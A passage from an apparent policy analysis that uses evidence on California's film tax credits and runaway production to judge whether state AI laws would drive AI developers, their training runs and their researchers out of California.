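The independent films split almost evenly between staying and leaving, as the Office's model predicted for independent features in the earlier programme, and the studio features were again more likely to leave. The 100 percent figure for relocating series is misleading because these series were already filming outside California and stayed where they were when the state refused them a credit. The Commission counts their $639 million as lost production, although California never had it. Without these series, the share of spending that left falls from 67 to 63 percent.

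### The dispute over the windfall share

*California Film and Television Tax Credit Program 2.0* (Sedgwick, Laferriere and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation (LAEDC), used the Commission's data to estimate what the credits were worth to the state. LAEDC, which works to attract and keep businesses in the county, wrote it for the Motion Picture Association, the major studios' trade body. The study repeated the figure of 157 out of 312 and estimated that those departures lost the state $7.7 billion in economic activity and 28,000 jobs. The Los Angeles Times, in *California lost $8 billion from runaway productions, report estimates*, described the findings as intended to build support for the credit and reported that their sponsors presented them on the set of a subsidised HBO series.

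According to the California Film Commission, productions that left the state spent $1.90 billion in 18 other states and $1.99 billion in other countries, including $1.2 billion in Canada. Sedgwick and colleagues, however, wrote that the 157 projects had gone to "another state".

The more serious difficulty was an assumption in the appendix that none of the 169 subsidised productions would have filmed in California without the credit, which set the windfall share at zero. Sedgwick and colleagues acknowledged that researchers usually make this assumption about states trying to attract a new industry, whereas California was trying to keep an old one, but they thought it was credible because productions were leaving for other places. Under that assumption, each dollar of credit brought in $1.07 in state and local taxes.

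The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2023-24 Budget* (2023) called the study's assumptions "implausible" and the $1.07 significantly overstated. The Film Commission's own records support the objection. Refused projects that stayed in California spent about $1.88 billion there between 2015 and 2020. Some of the successful applicants would very probably have stayed without a credit too.

The Office reviewed studies from around the country and concluded that film credits probably change the location of 25 to 75 percent of the projects that receive them. It used roughly the middle of that range. Projects with credits were spending about $2 billion a year in California, so it attributed about $1 billion of that to the credit, or 2 percent of the state's industry.

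LAEDC's *Responding to the Legislative Analyst's Office Review* defended its assumption by pointing out that only 11 of the 76 top-grossing features of 2018 had filmed mainly in California, while 22 had filmed mainly in Georgia. Those numbers show that many large films go elsewhere, but not that every film with a Californian credit would have left without it. LAEDC then argued that studies specific to California supported a figure much higher than 50 percent, and proposed 88 percent, near the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates on a list of four.

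Each of the four has a problem:

- The lowest, 75 percent, came from the Office's own lottery study. It is the share of spending that the credit influenced. The share of recipients was about two thirds.
- The figure of 81 to 87 percent came from Workman, whose 19 percent appears to be the source of the lower end. But LAEDC also reported Workman's finding that films which received the credit had 54 percentage points more of their filming locations in California, which suggests an effect on about half of the filming.
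- The 92 percent came from a 2012 study at the University of California, Los Angeles. The summary by UCLA-IRLE, the university's labour research institute, concludes more cautiously that productions "seem to follow the incentives".
- The highest, 100 percent, was LAEDC's 2022 study. That figure was the assumption in dispute, so it cannot count as evidence for itself.

The lottery study's 75 percent is still a reasonable figure for LAEDC's purpose, because tax revenue depends on how much projects spend, not on how many there are. It is also the highest figure the Office's 2023 range allows.

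LAEDC also claimed that the credit had enlarged the film industry by about 11 percent, some five times the Office's estimate. Most of the difference is because LAEDC compared the new spending with film alone, worth $16.4 billion, while the Office compared it with film and sound recording together, worth $44.9 billion. LAEDC's lower windfall share, which raised the share of influenced projects from 50 to 88 percent, multiplies the result by only about 1.8.

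The $1.07 return assumes that the credit influenced all of the spending. If it influenced 88 percent, a proportional reduction puts the return on a dollar of credit at about 94 cents. The return falls to about 72 cents at 67 percent, the share of refused projects' spending that left after 2015, and to about 54 cents at 50 percent. So the credit does not pay for itself even at 88 percent, LAEDC's preferred figure, and LAEDC wrote that it was not asserting that the Office should have found otherwise.

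The Office's preferred estimates were lower still, at 20 to 50 cents in state revenue, and LAEDC had a better case against those. One of the two studies behind them left out films shot abroad, a serious omission because California loses so much work to Canada and Britain. It also applied a tax rate from Louisiana to every state, though California taxes high incomes heavily.

Neither organisation was neutral about film credits. LAEDC was working for the studios' trade body in 2022, and the Office generally advises legislators to reject subsidies for particular industries. Even so, the Office reported in 2016 that two thirds of the recipients would have filmed elsewhere or not at all without the credit, and it described the programme as relatively well targeted. That finding is more persuasive because it goes against the Office's usual position.

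From 2015 the programme's rules called for producers to state that the credit was a significant factor in choosing the location. Producers would have signed this whether or not they were ready to leave, so their statements would not have shown which projects would leave without the credit.

California has since raised its credit from 20 percent to as much as 35 percent and made it refundable, according to FilmLA's *California's Creative Class Celebrates Expanded State Investment Amidst Continued Production Challenges*. GO-Biz, the governor's economic development office, reported that the 170 projects with credits in the first year of the expanded programme represented $6.6 billion of spending in California. Like the $6.1 billion from which the lottery study began, that total makes no deduction for projects that would have stayed without a credit.

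## Whether states gained or lost a film industry

Most of the producers whom California refused a credit took their projects elsewhere, but a shoot lasts only a few months. The states that paid for those shoots hoped that enough of them would leave behind sound stages, resident crews and local companies, and eventually a film industry. Opponents of state AI laws predict a loss on that larger scale, with California's AI industry re-forming somewhere else. Economists have tested whether film incentives built lasting industries by measuring the results years later.

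### Comparing states before and after

The economist Patrick Button (2019), in *Do Tax Incentives Affect Business Location and Economic Development?*, compiled a history of every state's film incentives from 1976 to 2017. He counted grants, rebates and credits that a producer could cash in or sell, and treated credits that only reduce a tax bill separately. He matched this history with filming locations from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), which covers almost everything, and Studio System, a professionally edited database of nationally distributed productions.

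Filming was growing nationwide when states adopted incentives, so comparing a state's productions before and after adoption would be misleading. Button used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in states that adopted incentives with the change in similar states that did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state goes from 10 television series a year to 14 after adopting an incentive, while similar states without one go from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is 4 minus 2, or 2 series a year.

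With dozens of states adopting at different times, Button did the same thing by regression:

IHS(Y) = β × SFI + state effect + year effect + controls + error

Y is the number of series filmed in a given state and year. SFI is 1 while the state has a film incentive and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes permanent differences between states, such as New York's size, and the year effect removes changes that happened everywhere at once. After these adjustments, β is the average effect of having an incentive. IHS is the inverse hyperbolic sine, log(Y + √(Y² + 1)), which behaves like a logarithm but also works when Y is zero. Button needed this because about a third of his state-years had no series. A β of 0.292 means the number of series rises by e^0.292 − 1, or 33.9 percent.

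Nobody can directly test the design's assumption that, without incentives, the adopting states would have followed the same path as the others. If filming was already growing faster in those states, the comparison overstates the incentive's effect. Button therefore ran each comparison twice, the second time allowing for each state's trend before adoption.

### What the adopting states gained

| Outcome | Ignoring earlier trends | Allowing for earlier trends |
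|---|---|---|
| Television series, IMDb | +33.9% | +6.4% (not significant) |
| Television series, Studio System | +55.4% | +37.7% |
| Feature films, IMDb | about −3% (not significant) | about −3% (not significant) |
| Feature films, Studio System | +7.9% | +5.4% (weakly significant) |
| Film production jobs, payroll records | no effect | +8.4% |
| Film production jobs, business register | −3.3% (weakly significant) | −4.0% (not significant) |

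In the IMDb data, television filming was already rising faster in states that later adopted incentives, so Button trusted the 6.4 percent estimate more than the 33.9 percent one. The Studio System data showed no such earlier trend, and the increase there began about a year after adoption and peaked twelve years after it.

These percentages apply to small numbers. Before adopting incentives, the average state had 10.4 series in IMDb and 2.7 in Studio System, so a 6.4 percent rise in IMDb is 0.67 of a series and a 55.4 percent rise in Studio System is 1.50 series. For feature films, even the top of the confidence interval is about 0.4 of a film a year. Button suspected that series respond more because they shoot for longer, which makes it worthwhile for a producer to learn an unfamiliar state's rules, locations and crews.

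The best estimate is that incentives added about 146 film jobs in the average adopting state, but data from the business register didn't confirm this gain. Button found no meaningful change in the number of film companies or their wages, and almost no change in related trades such as catering, hotels and truck rental. The payroll records omit independent contractors, who are common in film, so they could understate the gain. But in Louisiana and New Mexico, the two states that advocates usually cite as successes, film production had between four and seven employees for every contractor.

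The gains in Studio System series went to states that already had a medium-sized or large film industry, at least about the size of Oklahoma's. States with very small industries gained no series. This is the pattern expected from agglomeration, and it is discouraging for a state hoping to build an industry from nothing.

An established film industry would also outlast its subsidy. By 2017 fourteen states had repealed or suspended their incentives. In the Studio System data the extra series disappeared afterwards, while the IMDb data weakly suggested that some stayed. Button called the whole analysis preliminary because most repeals were recent. Michigan, one of the fourteen, spent about $500 million on a 40 percent credit between 2008 and 2015, according to Michael Thom's *The False Promise of Film Incentives* (2026), a paper for the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. The owners of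 a new studio in Pontiac defaulted on bonds that the state's public pension funds had guaranteed, and by some measures Michigan had fewer entertainment jobs than before the programme started.

### Which studios respond to which credits

Button's averages combine major studios such as Disney with independent filmmakers. *Motion picture production incentives and filming location decisions* (Mark Owens and Adam Rennhoff, 2021) estimates their responses separately, using films made from 1999 to 2013. It uses a discrete choice model, which estimates how much each feature of a place raises the chance that a producer picks it over the alternatives. Mid-sized studios responded to every kind of incentive, major studios responded only to refundable and transferable credits, and independents responded to none.

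This may explain why Button found so little movement in feature films. IMDb lists tens of thousands of them, and if most are small independent films whose producers don't respond to incentives, the totals would hide a response by the studios. Studio System, which leaves out films without national distribution, did show a small rise.

The result for independents is harder to reconcile with the California lottery, where the Legislative Analyst's Office predicted that about half of independent features would leave without a credit. But the Office studied producers who had applied for a subsidy, whereas Owens and Rennhoff's sample included independents who had never applied for one.

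Owens and Rennhoff also looked for a lasting industry in the states that attracted films and found no strong evidence of one.

### Jobs nationally and in California

Thom, who teaches public policy at the University of Southern California, studied film incentives in all fifty states from 1998 to 2013. According to his summary, incentives had no effect on the film industry's share of a state's economy or on its concentration there. Transferable credits had a trivial effect on jobs, and refundable credits raised wages slightly and temporarily. In a later study of the five states that spent the most on incentives, he found small job gains in Georgia and Massachusetts, offset by lower wages.

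The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, objected to the national study in *When Analyzing Data on Film Incentives* (2016) because Thom's figures included cinemas and sound recording. Outside California and New York, cinemas account for an average of 59 percent of the jobs in that category, and film credits don't increase cinema employment. The objection is sound. If at most 41 percent of the jobs counted are in production, a 10 percent rise in production jobs appears as an overall rise of about 4 percent or less.

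The association has an interest in the answer, but the flaw it found is real. That flaw does not show that the credits worked, because Button used figures for film production alone and still found almost no effect on jobs. The association reported that production employment grew twice as fast between 1998 and 2014 in states with credits above 20 percent as in states without incentives, but that comparison does not account for how large or fast-growing those states' industries were beforehand.

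*Time to Yell "Cut?"* (Thom, 2018) tests whether other states' subsidies reduced employment in California. It uses an interrupted time series, a method that projects the trend before a policy forward and looks for a break. The data are yearly employment from 1991 to 2016 in three job categories, one of which was production without cinemas or music. Neither California's own credit nor other states' incentives had a significant effect on any category, although other states' annual spending on incentives had grown from $700,000 in 1998 to about $1.6 billion in 2016. Employment in California followed the national labour market.

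This is good evidence against a collapse, but much weaker evidence that nothing happened. Thom had 26 yearly observations, only seven of them after the credit began, and film employment swings sharply from year to year. In February 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that credits enlarge California's film industry by just under 3 percent. With so few observations and such volatile employment, the test could easily miss an effect of that size, and could also miss an equally small loss to Georgia or Canada.

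### Why small gains and a high leave rate can both be true

Most projects refused an incentive in California's lottery left the state, yet the average state that offered an incentive gained only about one series. Both findings can hold because the projects that left California were spread across dozens of places.

Of the refused projects in the lottery study, 74 went to other American states over three years. Incentives were most widespread in July 2009, when 39 states offered them. If those states had shared the 74 projects equally, each would have gained fewer than two in three years. Another 41 projects went abroad, so no state gained them.

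Button's estimates from the Studio System database imply between 1.0 and 1.5 extra series per adopting state, or roughly 40 to 58 across 39 states, when the database recorded about 300 active series a year. So a change too small for most state governments to notice could amount to between an eighth and a fifth of national television production. This is an upper range, since Button's other database suggests much less, and he didn't estimate how many of the extra series would otherwise have been in California.

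The receiving states gained even less in jobs than in shoots because, as Button notes, producers usually bring their directors, leading actors and managers with them and hire less skilled workers locally. A state can therefore host a shoot without the people who choose the next location settling there.

### If even filming barely responds

Button concluded from his results that incentives are also unlikely to move other businesses, which find it harder to relocate. Incentives should have been most likely to work for film, because most scenes can be shot almost anywhere, filming needs little fixed equipment, and states were offering to pay back 20 to 30 percent of the cost. Social scientists call this a "most likely" case, and a theory's failure in such a case counts against it everywhere.

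Applied to AI, the argument would reassure legislators. If subsidies of 20 to 30 percent did not move the film industry, the much smaller cost of a disclosure law shouldn't move AI developers, who are more tied to their locations than film crews are.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because filming did respond to subsidies. Producers who were refused one left California in large numbers, but the film industry in the states they went to barely grew. Button's results are therefore strong evidence that subsidies seldom build an industry, but they don't give much reason to think that individual projects stay where they are.

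Filming may not be the activity most likely to move for good. A crew that can come to Louisiana for ten weeks can leave just as easily, so it may form few lasting ties there. A laboratory would move much less readily, but if it did, its staff would probably buy houses. Button lists studies that found meaningful effects from incentives, including a 2014 study by Moretti and Wilson of biotechnology, which is much harder to move than a film shoot.

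Most states adopted film incentives within a few years of each other, so each was competing with dozens of others. After allowing for earlier trends, Button found that the gains in Studio System series went mainly to states that had adopted by the early 2000s, when few had incentives. A state that had been the only one paying might have gained much more. All of his estimates also concern places that offered money, whereas an AI law adds a cost where the industry already is. California's own record is the closest film evidence for that situation.

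### California's slow decline

California had over 54 percent of American film production jobs in 2010 and 46 percent in 2023, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. Its production workforce was still more than two and a half times the size of New York's, the next largest, and the Office described it as fairly steady in size over two decades. If the number of jobs in California had stayed the same, that drop in share would mean that jobs in the rest of the country had grown by about 38 percent. So for most of the period, California mainly missed out on growth.

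The end point exaggerates the trend somewhat, because writers and actors went on strike in 2023 and film employment fell much further in California than in the country as a whole. By early 2025 the Office saw no sign of a recovery.

Other published shares are quite different because they count different workers. *Is California losing its dominance in the film industry?*, a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses the broad category that includes sound recording. California's share of that category was around 45 percent in the 1990s, dropped to about 40 percent around the 2001 recession, and has fallen below 30 percent since 2022. State subsidies alone don't easily explain the timing of these drops. Only a handful of states had a programme at the time of the earlier drop, and the number with one had barely changed for years when the later drop began.

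Film is a useful test of the claim that losses compound, because California has been losing shoots since the late 1990s. The Office wrote that further losses could "at some point" threaten the state's place as the centre of film-making by eroding the advantages of having everyone in the industry nearby, but it thought this had not yet happened. After a quarter of a century of subsidised competition, California's film industry, the country's largest, had shrunk relative to its rivals but had not collapsed.

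### What followed the larger credit

In 2025 California raised the annual limit on its film and TV tax credits from $330 million to $750 million. The credits had enlarged the industry by just under 3 percent, so if the effect grew in proportion, they would now enlarge it by about 6 percent. Filming in the Los Angeles area was falling much faster than that. FilmLA, the non-profit that handles film permits there, counts shoot days, each of which is one crew's permission to film on location for up to 24 hours. Its report *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* recorded 19,694 shoot days in 2025, down 16.1 percent from 2024.

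Feature filming in Los Angeles rose 52 percent in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Film industry and labor leaders celebrate Governor Newsom's expanded California Film* (2026) attributed the rise to the programme's expansion. According to FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* (2026), projects with credits accounted for 21.8 percent of the quarter's 687 feature shoot days, or about 150, while the total rose by 236 days. Even if none of the credited films would have come to Los Angeles otherwise, they explain less than two thirds of the rise. In the next quarter, feature filming was 19.9 percent below its level a year earlier, according to FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026).

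MyNewsLA's *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) covers the third quarter. The total for the three quarters is a steadier measure than any single quarter.

| Los Angeles shoot days, January to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature films | 1,526 | 1,663 | +9% |
| Television other than reality shows | 2,593 | 2,434 | −6% |
| Reality television | 2,742 | 1,769 | −35% |
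| Commercials | 2,156 | 1,899 | −12% |
| Everything else, such as student films and online video | 6,052 | 6,238 | +3% |
| Total | 15,069 | 14,003 | −7% |

Reality television and commercials together lost 1,230 days, more than the total decline. Commercials cannot get the credit, and the only reality shows the expansion made eligible are competitions. Feature films and other television, which the credit is mainly for, stayed almost level at about 4,100 days.

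In the third quarter, projects with a credit logged 505 shoot days, up from 242 a year earlier, while the total for feature films and television other than reality shows went from 1,314 days to 1,303. Filming without a credit therefore fell by about as much as filming with one rose. Keeping the total level after a 16 percent fall may be an achievement, since some of the uncredited work probably disappeared in the general slump and the credit brought in filming to replace it. But some of that work may have qualified for a credit itself, because the expansion admitted comedies with short episodes that the old rules had excluded. No study has yet measured how much of the new programme's credited filming would have happened anyway, as the lottery study did for the old one, so that share is unknown.

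The CBS drama *Tracker* moved from British Columbia to Los Angeles for its fourth season, and its showrunner said California's incentive had made the move possible.

It is also early to judge the larger programme. Producers have 180 days to start filming after they win a credit, and the permit counts leave out work on sound stages, where most Los Angeles comedies are filmed. LAist's *Saving Hollywood?* (2026) reported in August that a new cap on business tax credits had limited studios' use of the film credit, and that state leaders had a remedy. The larger programme was therefore worth less to some studios than its headline figure for part of its first year.

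### Moves and the worldwide slump

Theatrical film production in Los Angeles County fell 52 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). That decline includes both films that moved elsewhere and films that were never made, and only the films that moved are evidence about whether production relocates.

Figures from ProdPro, a company that tracks productions and estimates their budgets, help separate the effect of filming moving abroad from that of a worldwide decline. TheWrap's *Studio Execs' Top 5 Preferred Production Locations Don't Include the US* reported that worldwide spending on series and films fell about 12 percent between 2022 and 2024. For projects costing $40 million or more, ProdPro's *2025 TV & Film Outlook Report* (2025) put the American decline at 26 percent, to $14.5 billion. Spending rose slightly in Britain and Canada and by 14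 percent in Australia and New Zealand. Across all these countries, including the United States, it fell about 14 percent. If American spending had fallen at that rate, it would have dropped by some $2.8 billion instead of $5.1 billion. A little under half of the American loss therefore reflects a change in where people filmed, and the rest reflects less filming.

Location mattered more in 2025. The table's first two columns come from ProdPro's *2026 TV & Film Industry Outlook Report* (2026), and the dollar changes are calculated from those columns. ProdPro has revised its 2024 figures, so the end of the first period does not exactly match the start of the second.

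| Projects of $40 million or more | 2025 spending ($ billion) | Change from 2024 | Change ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.15 | −20% | −3.0 |
| United Kingdom | 6.97 | +15% | +0.9 |
| Canada | 4.61 | −13% | −0.7 |
| Germany, Hungary and Czech Republic | 1.53 | +78% | +0.7 |
| Australia | 1.11 | −5% | −0.1 |
| Ireland | 0.32 | +42% | +0.1 |

Spending across these places fell by about 7 percent. At that rate the United States would have lost $1.1 billion. It lost $3.0 billion, so nearly two thirds of the loss came from its smaller share of the total. The budgets are estimates, and a few very large productions can greatly change a country's total, but the direction agrees with a study that Hollywood unions commissioned. That study came out while the industry was lobbying Congress for a federal incentive, and *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the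 US* (Fuster, 2026) reported its main finding.

Los Angeles seems to have lost less to other places than the country as a whole has, at least by number of productions. According to Project Casting's *Los Angeles Still #1 for Film & TV Production*, the region filmed 18.3 percent of the English-language scripted films and series released in 2025, down from 18.5 percent in 2023, while total output shrank. Because productions are usually released a year or so after they are shot, these figures largely miss filming done in 2025. They also count a low-budget comedy and a $200 million film equally.

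Studio executives say that subsidies guide where they film. In ProdPro's January 2026 survey, they estimated that about 70 percent of their projects film in the cheapest workable location. New York ranked first among their preferred locations for 2026 and 2027, and California ranked third. A year earlier, before both states raised their subsidies, no American location had made the top five. American production spending then stabilised in the first quarter of 2026 after four years of losing global share, according to TheWrap's *US Finally Stems the Bleeding in Film Production* (2026).

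The slump has also reached the places that gained from California. ProdPro blamed Canada's fall largely on American television networks ordering less. Georgia took more of the projects refused in the lottery than any other state, and its film programme costs more than $1 billion a year. Sicurella (2026) reported in *Georgia film and TV production spending slips to $2B, a 10-year low* that productions spent about $2 billion there in the year to June 2026, the least in about a decade.

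## Whether AI work can move as easily as a film shoot

Subsidies moved film shoots much more easily than they moved film industries, because a shoot is temporary. A producer hires a crew in Georgia or British Columbia for a few months, while the studio, the writers and many of the editors stay in Los Angeles. Some parts of an AI developer's work also move easily and others don't, so the film evidence fits some of that work much better than the rest.

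### The parts of an AI developer

The part of AI work most like a film shoot is the training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model. Researchers write the training code in an office and send it to a data centre, where a very large number of chips run it. Engineers monitor the run remotely. A developer can therefore train a model in Indiana without having any researchers there, whereas a film shot in Georgia needs its actors and crew on location.

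| Part of an AI developer | Nearest part of film-making | What moving it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The shoot | Renting chips in another state |
| Research staff | Writers, directors and editors | Persuading people to move house, or replacing them |
| Legal home | The studio's headquarters | Legal filings and a new head office, with most staff free to stay put |
| Running the finished model for users | Streaming servers | Copying the model to another data centre |
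| Sales | The audience | Nothing can move it, because the customers stay where they are |

Renting chips elsewhere can take longer than booking a film crew, because data centres are very expensive to build and wait years for electricity. Gittelsohn and Ma (2025) reported both constraints for Bloomberg in *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power*. Digital Realty, which owns more than 300 data centres, told them that a fully outfitted one in the United States costs about $13.3 million per megawatt, so a 1,000-megawatt site would cost about $13 billion. Tenants had already taken 74 percent of the capacity under construction nationally. A developer that decided to leave a state next month might find no space available elsewhere, but one that already rents in several states can move its next training run to another of them.

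### Where the computing is

The largest AI data centres are already outside California. The research group Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The table shows Epoch AI's current estimates of the power available to each site's computers and its records of who uses the site.

| Site | Location | Power for computing (megawatts) | Developers using it |
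|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 946 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and others |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 | Microsoft |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 473 | Not listed |

The next generation of sites follows the same pattern. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the five with the greatest planned capacity are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), OpenAI's Stargate project has seven American sites, with three in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. Developers can also do their computing away from their own premises, even at a competitor's site, as Anthropic does at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

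California has many data centres, but they are small by comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026) found that every existing one uses less than 100 megawatts. It used applications to install backup generators to identify 19 large data centres, built or planned, with an average peak demand of 92 megawatts. Seventeen of them are in the San Francisco Bay Area. Together, the 19 would draw about 1.75 gigawatts, less than the 2.26 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects the computers at a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to need by 2028.

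Epoch AI's lists can't show how much AI computing California has. They concentrate on sites that will reach roughly 100 megawatts or more, which would exclude most Californian centres, whatever they are used for. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also estimated its coverage at 44 percent of the world's AI computing in September 2026. But the lists are good evidence about the largest training runs, which need the largest sites.

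This geography has little to do with AI safety. Gittelsohn and Ma found that developers were building the largest complexes in Texas, Pennsylvania, Louisiana and New Mexico, where electricity costs less. Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build a data centre in Santa Clara, home of the chip-maker Nvidia, and six years later the building was empty because it lacked full power. The city's utility expects to finish a $450 million upgrade in 2028. Long delays are common elsewhere too, and some large customers in northern Virginia face waits of up to seven years.

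One Californian rule did influence the size of these sites. The state's energy commission licenses any thermal power plant over 50 megawatts, including a data centre's backup generators, but can exempt plants under 100 megawatts. The Union of Concerned Scientists says this exemption partly explains why no Californian data centre exceeds that size. GlobeSt's *Investors Eye Data Center Construction in California as Availability Remains Scarce* (2026) reports the property firm JLL's finding that California is losing development to neighbouring states and is considering changes to attract larger projects. So data centre developers do respond to state rules, at least those that apply to the site itself.

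Some computing is better done near its users. Smaller Californian data centres serve customers such as high-frequency traders and autonomous-vehicle operators, who pay more for land and power to avoid the delay of a long connection. A person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice that delay, so a developer can run most of its finished models in other states and still serve users in California.

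AI already resembles film after two decades of runaway production, with the physical work spread across the country and the people who plan it concentrated in one place. Unlike film studios, many AI developers never had their largest data centres in California, so the state has few of the largest training sites to lose.

### Where the researchers are

Opponents of SB 1047 supported their warnings with 2023 figures on how much California had to lose. According to CalChamber, Bay Area companies posted 59 percent of the country's AI job advertisements and received 52.6 percent of the world's investment in AI start-ups.

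The Bay Area's share of AI investment has risen. HumanX's *AI Investment Doubles to $211B* (2026), a release based on data from the start-up database Crunchbase, put worldwide funding for AI companies at $211 billion in 2025. The Bay Area received $126 billion, or 60 percent. This percentage and the earlier one come from different compilations, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The Bay Area's share is larger among American companies alone, at about 80 percent of the $578 billion invested since 2020, according to the property firm CBRE.

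The job figure is harder to update because it depends heavily on what counts as an AI job. CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent* (2026) reports that the Bay Area has one sixth of American workers with specialist AI skills. That is far below 59 percent, but it doesn't show that the share has collapsed since 2023, because the older figure counted job advertisements, while CBRE counts workers in every industry, including a bank's data scientist in Charlotte.

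Counts of job advertisements also vary. Axios (2025) reported that the University of Maryland and the job-listing company LinkUp found nearly 2,000 AI postings in New York in January 2025 and 1,188 in San Francisco, which ranked fourth. But they counted San Jose separately, and it ranked third. San Jose must therefore have had at least 1,188 postings, so the two cities together had at least 2,376, more than New York.

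| Metropolitan area | AI workers, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 98,699 |
| New York | 67,949 |
| Seattle | 41,591 |
| Washington, D.C. | 33,515 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 29,840 |
| Los Angeles and Orange County | 28,600 |

These counts come from CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026). They don't separate out researchers at frontier developers, who are a tiny fraction of the total. The investment figures are probably a better guide to where those researchers work, since a few very large laboratories receive much of the money.

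AI companies have also made it harder to work remotely. In April 2026, 7 percent of Bay Area technology postings offered remote work, down from 24 percent in mid-2022, and CBRE reports that AI companies largely require full-time attendance. Its research director, quoted in The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco*, said staff come in at least four days a week and usually "five or six". Y Combinator's premise that AI work is portable holds for the computing, but it has become less true for the engineers since 2022.

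Technology companies pay a large premium to be in the Bay Area. CBRE estimates that a typical 500-person technology company spends $91 million a year on staff and offices there, compared with $36 million in Quebec City, the cheapest market it covers. A law that cost such a company $2 million a year, as in the earlier invented example, would raise its Bay Area costs by about 2 percent. A company willing to pay the existing premium is unlikely to leave over that increase alone, though some that are already close to leaving might.

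### The jobs that have gone elsewhere

The Bay Area's technology workforce as a whole fell by 23,900 between 2022 and 2025, to 375,730, while New York's grew by 30,640 and became the largest in the country. Dallas added 37,230 technology workers. The Daily Economy's *Why California Is Bleeding Tech Jobs*, an opinion piece, says that California's share of American technology jobs has fallen from about 19 percent before 2020 to closer to 16 percent. It argues that companies begin in California, where the investors are, and hire in cheaper states as they grow.

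Company headquarters have moved too. California Policy Center's *California's Economy Grows More Dependent on AI* names X, HP and Oracle among the companies that have left and warns that more could follow if the state adds taxes or AI rules. These moves show that even a large company can move its legal home, but a headquarters address is weak evidence of where its engineers work.

CBRE's figures suggest that AI jobs are also spreading, although the firm emphasises the Bay Area's lead. The region added "more than 20,000" AI workers in a year. If the number was close to 20,000, its AI workforce grew by about a quarter, while the total for the United States and Canada grew by 45 percent. The Bay Area's share of that total would have fallen from about 15 percent to 13 percent.

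This is the best evidence here against the view that the cluster keeps everyone from leaving, but its bearing on frontier research is less clear. The Next Web points out that CBRE doesn't separate new hires from existing staff whose jobs now count as AI work. A fall in the Bay Area's share could mean that insurers and hospitals elsewhere are adopting AI, which would not hurt California, or that developers are opening research offices in other cities. CBRE credits New York's growth largely to hiring in finance, which better fits the first explanation.

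### How research responds to cost

Economists have studied how much research moves when one state makes it cheaper than another. The closest equivalent to a film incentive for research is a state research and development (R&D) tax credit, which reduces a company's tax based on its research spending in the state. Minnesota introduced one in 1982, and 32 states had one by 2006.

Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, used these credits to estimate the mobility of research. He calculated what a dollar of research cost a company in each state after taxes and credits, and related that cost to companies' research spending from 1981 to 2004:

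log R = λ log R(previous year) − γ log C(in state) + η log C(other states) + controls + state effect + year effect + error

R is company-funded research spending in a state, and C is its after-tax cost. The state and year effects serve the same purpose as in Button's film study. The equation includes the previous year's spending because companies adjust slowly, so a change in cost keeps affecting spending after the first year. The long-run response is γ / (1 − λ). In one version, Wilson found γ = 1.43 and λ = 0.45, which gives 1.43 / 0.55, or about 2.6.

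He concluded that a 1 percent rise in the cost of research in a state reduces research there by about 2.5 percent in the long run, while a 1 percent rise in other states' costs increases research in that state by about the same amount. The two effects cancel out when every state's cost changes together, so he wrote that "nearly all" of the research a state gains from a credit comes from other states.

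The first result is more reliable than the second. The response to a state's own cost stayed between 2.2 and 2.6 across versions of the model, while the response to other states' costs ranged from 3.7 to 8.5, depending on how many other states he included, with wide margins of error. It is safer to conclude that much of the gain came from other states than that the net effect was exactly zero.

California's lottery credits were worth about 12 percent of a film project's spending in the state. Of the projects that were refused credits but still got made, roughly 60 percent went elsewhere. Wilson's estimate implies that if the cost of research in a state rose by 12 percent, the state would eventually lose about a quarter of its research. This rough comparison suggests that research is less mobile than filming but still quite mobile. The true gap may be smaller, because the film producers who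 applied for credits were probably more willing to move than most.

Research spending can move without any researcher moving, since a company with laboratories in two states can expand one of them. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) tracked the researchers themselves, using the home addresses on patent applications to see which star scientists changed state between 1977 and 2010. It defined stars as those in the top 5 percent by number of patents over the previous ten years. For every pair of states in each year, it compared the number of stars who moved from one to the other with the number who stayed, and tested whether that ratio changed when the tax gap between the two states changed. Because it compared each pair with itself over time, California's permanent attractions could not distort the result.

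Moves responded strongly to taxes:

- A 1 percent rise in after-tax income in one state relative to another raised the net flow of stars towards it by 1.8 percent in the long run.
- The equivalent figure for corporate income tax was 1.9.

These percentages apply to the number of people who move, which is small in any year. After a personal tax cut that raised after-tax income by 1 percent, the number of stars living in a state grew by only about 0.4 percent a year. When New York cut its top rate from 7.5 to 6.85 percent in 2006, it gained about three extra stars a year, which would add 2.6 percent to its total after a decade.

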